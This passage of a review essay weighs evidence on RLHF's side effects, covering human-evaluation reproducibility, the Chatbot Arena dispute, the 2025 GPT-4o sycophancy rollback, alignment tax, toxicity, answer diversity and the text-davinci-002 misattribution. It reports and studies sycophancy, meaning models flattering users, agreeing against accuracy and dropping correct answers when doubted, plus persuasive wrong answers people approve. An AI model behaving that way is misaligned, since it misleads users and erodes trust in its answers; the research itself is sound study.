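The human results still show that people under time pressure can accept persuasive wrong answers, even with the source in front of them, but the reading experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often people would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. They also did not rerun the programming experiment or the one with the task-specific reward. The programming experiment's code cuts off about a third of the problems, which is a milder flaw. But Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing the two easiest tests, to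 imitate their evaluators, so that experiment used no reward model trained on human preferences.

### Do human evaluations repeat?

Many published human evaluations can't be repeated closely enough to check whether the reported win rates measure better answers. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how ReproHum, a project in which several laboratories repeat human evaluations of language systems, looked for experiments to repeat. Few papers came with enough information, many authors didn't reply to questions, and nearly all the experiments the project selected turned out to have flaws.

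InstructGPT's evaluation has the same problem, because without the customers' prompts a new panel can't judge the same pairs of answers.

Small differences in the form can change the results. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. InstructGPT's labellers filled in their list of yes-or-no questions before ranking the answers. Labellers in a replication who are asked only "which answer is better?" may therefore give less weight to invented facts than OpenAI's labellers did.

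Raters who dislike an answer for one reason can also become more likely to find other faults in it. Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers should have been about as accurate as the others, but crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. Labellers who disliked a GPT-3 answer may likewise have been quicker to find other faults in it, which could slightly inflate InstructGPT's lead on the narrower questions.

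### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena avoids some of these problems by collecting fresh votes from a very large number of people. Its rankings became important enough for companies to advertise, which led to a dispute about fairness. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They also argued that these companies received more of the Arena's data and could use it to tune their models to its voters' preferences.

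Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model and picks the one with the highest rating. If each rating has a standard error of 10 Elo points, the highest will on average be about 15 points too high, which is equivalent to a win rate of 52% against an equal model. That is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model several places in the ranking when the top models have similar ratings.

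The Arena's operators replied that any developer could test models before release, and they disputed some of the paper's figures and its simulations. They also pointed out that versions of a model differ, so the top scorer may be the best one. Luck may still have raised its score. Fresh votes on the released model would remove the luck from its rating, but not an advantage gained by tuning the model to the voters' tastes.

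### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its offline evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy.

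The update included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but it didn't publish an experiment that isolated the new reward's effect. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the trial's favourable ratings may have reflected the sycophancy. OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems like this one as reasons to block future releases, even when ratings and trial results look good.

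## Have the reported side effects held up?

Lower benchmark scores and less varied answers have appeared again in later models, but supervised fine-tuning alone can cause them. InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness and toxicity were small and depended on the test conditions. Researchers still disagree about how much RLHF contributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.

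### Lost benchmark performance

OpenAI's researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what a model loses elsewhere when it learns to follow instructions. Plain PPO lowered scores on public tests such as SQuADv2 and DROP, which ask questions about a passage, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in training on web text. With its coefficients filled in, the objective of this version, PPO-ptx, is

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - 0.02\,\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + 27.8\;E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

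The 27.8 is $\gamma$, the weight that the policy's training objective gives to predicting ordinary web text well. For each minibatch, the training program calculates the PPO gradient and then the web text gradient, multiplies the second by 27.8 and adds the two. Over the whole run, the policy generated 256,000 answers and trained on about two million pieces of web text, eight times as many.

The team found that a stronger KL penalty, though simpler, worked less well. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely use.

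Another team would need to check the pretraining coefficient of 27.8 before reusing it. As written, the formula adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a text, but many training programs average them. Ouyang and colleagues don't specify which they did when they describe the training. For a text of 2,000 tokens, the choice changes the weight of the pretraining term by a factor of 2,000.

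Mixing in web text reduced the alignment tax but didn't eliminate it. PPO-ptx, which was trained this way, beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but still trailed it on other tests. OpenAI overstated this result in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its announcement of the models, where it claimed to have shown that it didn't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities.

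The size of the tax seems to depend on the size of the model. Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of Anthropic's small models but cost the large ones little. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) fits this pattern at the small end, with a pronounced tax on OpenLLaMA-3B. Many of the usual methods for preventing forgetting also gave up some of what RLHF had gained, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had seen no such cost in their labellers' preferences. The best compromise was surprisingly crude. It averages the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

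$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

An $\alpha$ of 0.5 puts every weight halfway between the two versions. Averaging needs no pretraining text, which helps when a model's developer keeps that text private. The researchers extended the result to Mistral-7B, using a public preference model and GPT-4 as judges.

Supervised fine-tuning can produce the alignment tax without reinforcement learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports severe losses from ordinary SFT on tasks outside the training data, such as school maths and general knowledge, in experiments that included Qwen3-4B-Base. A version of SFT that limits how far training can change the model, much as PPO does, reduced these losses. Ouyang and colleagues measured InstructGPT's losses against GPT-3, so some of them may come from the SFT stage.

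Evidence from larger open models is limited and mixed. OpenAssistant's 30B model, for example, kept its average score on language tests after PPO but got worse at coding. The general claim that tuning can lower benchmark performance has replicated, but OpenAI's remedy has much less independent support. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, credits the remedy with substantially reducing this loss, but it repeats OpenAI's own finding rather than reporting a new test.

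### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model that answered "I have no comment" every time would be 100% truthful but useless, so the more demanding measure is the share of answers that are both true and informative.

The team acknowledged that automatic scores from language models trained to recognise true and informative answers overstated InstructGPT's gains. The human ratings are better evidence, and they show a small improvement even when the models weren't instructed to be truthful.

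The exception, a slight decline at 1.3B, is awkward because the paper's most famous claim is that labellers preferred this model's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3. That preference wasn't due to greater accuracy on questions that invite common falsehoods.

### Toxicity and bias

The toxicity result depends almost entirely on what the prompt asks for. Ouyang and colleagues used 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and had the models complete them under three conditions:

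| Instruction before the sentence | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | About 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| None | No advantage |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | More toxic than a GPT-3 of the same size |

The first two results were similar whether people or the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated the text. The simplest explanation for all three is that InstructGPT does what the prompt asks more reliably than GPT-3, whether that makes its output better or worse. If so, summarizing the results as "InstructGPT is less toxic" would be misleading. OpenAI also checked whether the models' answers to customers' prompts contained sexual or violent content, abuse, or insults to protected groups. It found no significant improvement, because both models rarely produced any.

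For bias, the team reported no significant improvement, but the measure is open to question. One test offers two sentences that differ in a single word, such as a mechanic who is "he" or "she", and calculates the entropy of the model's choice:

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

A model that gives each sentence a 50% chance scores 1 bit, the maximum, and counts as unbiased. A model that gives "he" 90% scores 0.47 bits, as does one that gives "she" 90%, so the score doesn't distinguish a model that follows a stereotype from one that reverses it. Training that makes a model more certain about everything would also lower the score, even if it didn't change the model's stereotypes.

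Anthropic's results are similar to OpenAI's. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, Anthropic's RLHF models expressed better sentiment towards all groups but had biases similar to those of the underlying language models when those models were sampled with little variety. None of these results describes current assistants. OpenAI hadn't trained InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests, so its toxicity under a hostile prompt is a poor guide to a model that has had such training.

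### Less varied answers

There is a good theoretical reason to expect RLHF to reduce variety. Suppose the SFT model gives three answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The optimal policy scales each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO. It would give the top answer 37% of the time with a $\beta$ of 1, but 99.3% of the time with InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, even though a labeller might barely notice the difference between the three. Real PPO runs move towards this optimum but stop well short of it.

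*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect by comparing SFT, best-of-n sampling and PPO on summarisation and instruction following. Best-of-n is a useful control because it uses a reward model without changing the policy. PPO generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike its training data, but its answers to any one prompt were much more alike. By some measures, its answers to different prompts were also more alike.

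Newer experiments suggest that developers can recover some of this variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a novelty bonus to the reward. On Reddit summaries, output diversity rose by 17% over ordinary PPO for Gemma 2B, 6% for Gemma 7B, and 18% and 14% for two small Llama 3.2 models. The researchers report a favourable balance between variety and quality, so PPO with a standard reward probably reduces variety more than necessary.

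But a drop in variety doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused it. Researchers who had only OpenAI's commercial models to study made the mistake of assuming it did. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B and found that SFT changed the model's next-token probabilities more widely. SFT also left their entropy substantially below the pretrained model's, which shows that imitation alone can make a model much more certain of what comes next. The reinforcement learning in that experiment used maths problems with checkable answers, so the ranking of the two methods may not carry over to RLHF.

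### The text-davinci-002 mistake

In late 2022, a researcher writing as janus published "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" on the forum LessWrong. The post reported that text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's main commercial models, often assigned extremely high probability to one outcome when many were reasonable. The model also kept returning to the same patterns, which janus called attractors.

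OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, but nobody had checked before attributing the model's behaviour to it. The explanation seemed satisfying because pretraining rewards a model for spreading its probability over every plausible continuation, while reinforcement learning rewards it for finding a high-scoring answer and sticking to it. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported hearing from several credible sources that the model had not been trained with RLHF, apologised for spreading the mistake, and took RLHF out of the original title. By then, janus had discussed the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had objected.

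According to OpenAI's "Model index for researchers", the company trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Only text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO against a reward model.

| Model | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|
| davinci | None |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME |
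| text-davinci-002 | FeedME, from a newer pretrained model |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO against a reward model |

The correction shows that this kind of collapse can happen without RLHF, but RLHF may still cause it, and janus pointed to other cases where it seemed to. RLHF may also have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. When someone asked which models had written the top-rated outputs, Jan Leike of OpenAI answered that they were a mix of previously trained models, with very few outputs from pretrained models, if any. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned their behavior by imitating their outputs. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the mix for outsiders to tell.

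Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists text-davinci-002 and its pretrained relative code-davinci-002 under GPT-3.5, but readers also tended to assume that text-davinci-002 was a tuned version of the original GPT-3. Anyone who compared it with davinci to see what tuning does was therefore also comparing two different pretrained models.

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closest to isolating the effect of PPO. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* had seen head-to-head comparisons of the two models and thought they suggested a real but modest difference. Even this comparison isn't controlled, because OpenAI may have changed the data along with the algorithm.

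The mistake affects any study that treated text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002 as an RLHF model. It doesn't affect the comparisons with Davinci003 in LIMA and AlpacaFarm, because that model was trained with PPO.

### Did OpenAI mislead its readers?

In February 2025, a post on LessWrong accused OpenAI of lying about whether its default models had been trained with RLHF. The case rests mainly on two documents from 2022. In the paper, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tune GPT-3 with RLHF and "call the resulting models InstructGPT". In the announcement, OpenAI described the same technique and said "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on its commercial service. Almost everyone concluded that the default models had been trained with RLHF. The accuser challenged others to find anyone who had read the announcement correctly before the index appeared, and argued that OpenAI had lied, or at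 least been extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022, but was less sure about the period after that.

Others replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper. They agreed that the documentation made the mistake easy to make and that the company had done little to correct it, although some of its researchers had corrected it.

The best evidence in OpenAI's defence is a footnote to the announcement. It says that the deployed models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI promised to describe in a later publication. A company trying to hide the difference would probably not have mentioned it. But "slightly different" is a strange description of a method that leaves out reinforcement learning, when the main text calls RLHF the core technique. The footnote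 makes it hard to call the announcement a plain lie, but the announcement was still seriously misleading, because readers who wanted to know what they were testing had to find one sentence in the notes and guess what it meant.

### Where does sycophancy come from?

The popular explanation for sycophancy is that people reward agreement, so a model trained on their approval learns to agree. There is good evidence for the first half. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in human preference data that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimizing against such a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful. They also found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, on four kinds of writing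 task. OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that training on user ratings can also make a model sycophantic.

Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) had already found sycophancy in models with no RLHF. In its test, a user gives a short biography that includes an opinion, for instance that recent research on language generation is going well, and then asks the model whether it agrees with a related claim. Larger models sided with the user much more often, and the amount of RLHF made little difference. People sometimes cite this paper as evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy, which is close to the opposite of the result.

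#### The missing pattern in OpenAI's models

A pseudonymous researcher found it odd that a pretrained model would be so sure that an unknown "Assistant" shares the user's opinion, and ran one of Anthropic's tests on OpenAI's models. These are the results for opinions about language research, where 50% means no tendency to agree:

| Model | Training after pretraining | Agreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
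| davinci | None | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | None | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO | 93% |

The pretrained models showed little or no sycophancy. Two of the tuned models showed a great deal, and text-davinci-002, which was not trained with PPO, agreed with users about as often as text-davinci-003. This suggests that something in the tuning data or the newer pretrained model mattered more than the algorithm. If researchers had still believed that both were RLHF models, the same results would have looked like strong evidence against RLHF.

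*OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* later presented a cleaner version of the analysis, with public code. It confirmed that sycophancy didn't grow with size in OpenAI's pretrained models, and prompted a useful attempt to explain the disagreement with Anthropic's results.

One of the Anthropic researchers asked which statistic the new analysis used. Anthropic had counted the questions on which the agreeable answer was more likely, while the new analysis had averaged the probabilities of that answer. These methods can give very different results. If a model gives the agreeable answer a 55% chance on every question, Anthropic's method gives 100%, while averaging gives 55%. Recalculating the results Anthropic's way changed little.

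Someone else noticed that the prompts left out a phrase Anthropic had used, "I believe the best answer is". Adding it raised davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% but lowered the newer davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%, so a large gap remained. A commenter with access to the pretrained version of GPT-4 reported 56.7%. Others wondered whether Anthropic's model with no RLHF had already received some training as an assistant, but this didn't settle the matter either. The two companies' pretrained models apparently behave differently on the same test, and the most natural explanation is a difference in their pretraining text, which outsiders can't inspect.

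#### Deference and giving way

The newest evidence suggests that researchers debating sycophancy have been arguing about two different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly.

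Most earlier studies counted how often a model changed its answer, which depends on both how strongly the user's claim influences the model and how sure the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues separate the two by measuring the model's lead, the log probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests. They measure the claim's influence by how much it reduces this lead.

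| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer and suggested answer, before | 80% and 5% | 50% and 20% |
| Lead before the suggestion | 2.77 | 0.92 |
| Push from "I think the answer is B" | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Lead after the suggestion | 0.69 | −1.16 |
| Changes its answer? | No | Yes |

In this invented example, the suggestion influences both models equally, but counting changed answers would make only Model B look sycophantic. Tuning tends to make models more certain, so a tuned model can change its answers less often than its pretrained version even if the user's claim influences it just as much.

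By this measure, every pretrained model deferred to claims in the prompt. All of them gave more weight to a professor than to someone described as usually wrong, and the tuned models ranked the sources in the same order. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every tuned checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its pretrained version did, regardless of how sure it had been. If the user also named an alternative, most tuned models gave up answers they had been sure of nearly as often as ones they had been unsure of, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

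Two of the tuned checkpoints had been through SFT but no preference training, so models can start giving way before they learn from any comparisons. Yao and colleagues cite two recent studies with different results. In one, this behaviour grew mainly during preference training. In the other, small pretrained models abandoned their answers about half the time. The findings may conflict partly because studies put pretrained models into conversations in different ways.

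Studies also define sycophancy differently. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways of measuring it and found that researchers weren't checking any of them against what people perceive as sycophantic. A model that defers to a professor on a factual question may be using reasonable evidence, but it is harder to defend one that drops a correct answer because someone sounded doubtful, which is the behaviour the newest study traces to tuning.

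### Can anyone still rerun the tests on OpenAI's models?

Outsiders can no longer check most of the OpenAI results directly. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it shut down davinci and the three text-davinci models on 4 January 2024. Microsoft scheduled its own copies of text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002 to retire on 14 June 2024. OpenAI has also taken down the model index, although an archived copy survives. Without that copy, a newcomer would have only the paper and the announcement, and could easily repeat the original mistake.

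The official replacements were never good substitutes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as "trained similarly to text-davinci-003", but OpenAI offered no matching version without PPO. It replaced davinci with a new pretrained model called davinci-002. This name is easily confused with text-davinci-002, which people had already shortened to "davinci-002", as in Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*. OpenAI scheduled both replacements for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

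Researchers can still reanalyse saved outputs from the old models, and they can test for the same side effects in open model families that include a checkpoint from every training stage. The families that Yao and colleagues studied were trained on preferences with DPO, so researchers can't use them to measure the effects of PPO with human comparisons. To measure those effects, a team would have to train two copies of the same pretrained model using the same human labels, one on the top-rated answers and the other with PPO, and then measure how varied and how sycophantic each copy's answers are.
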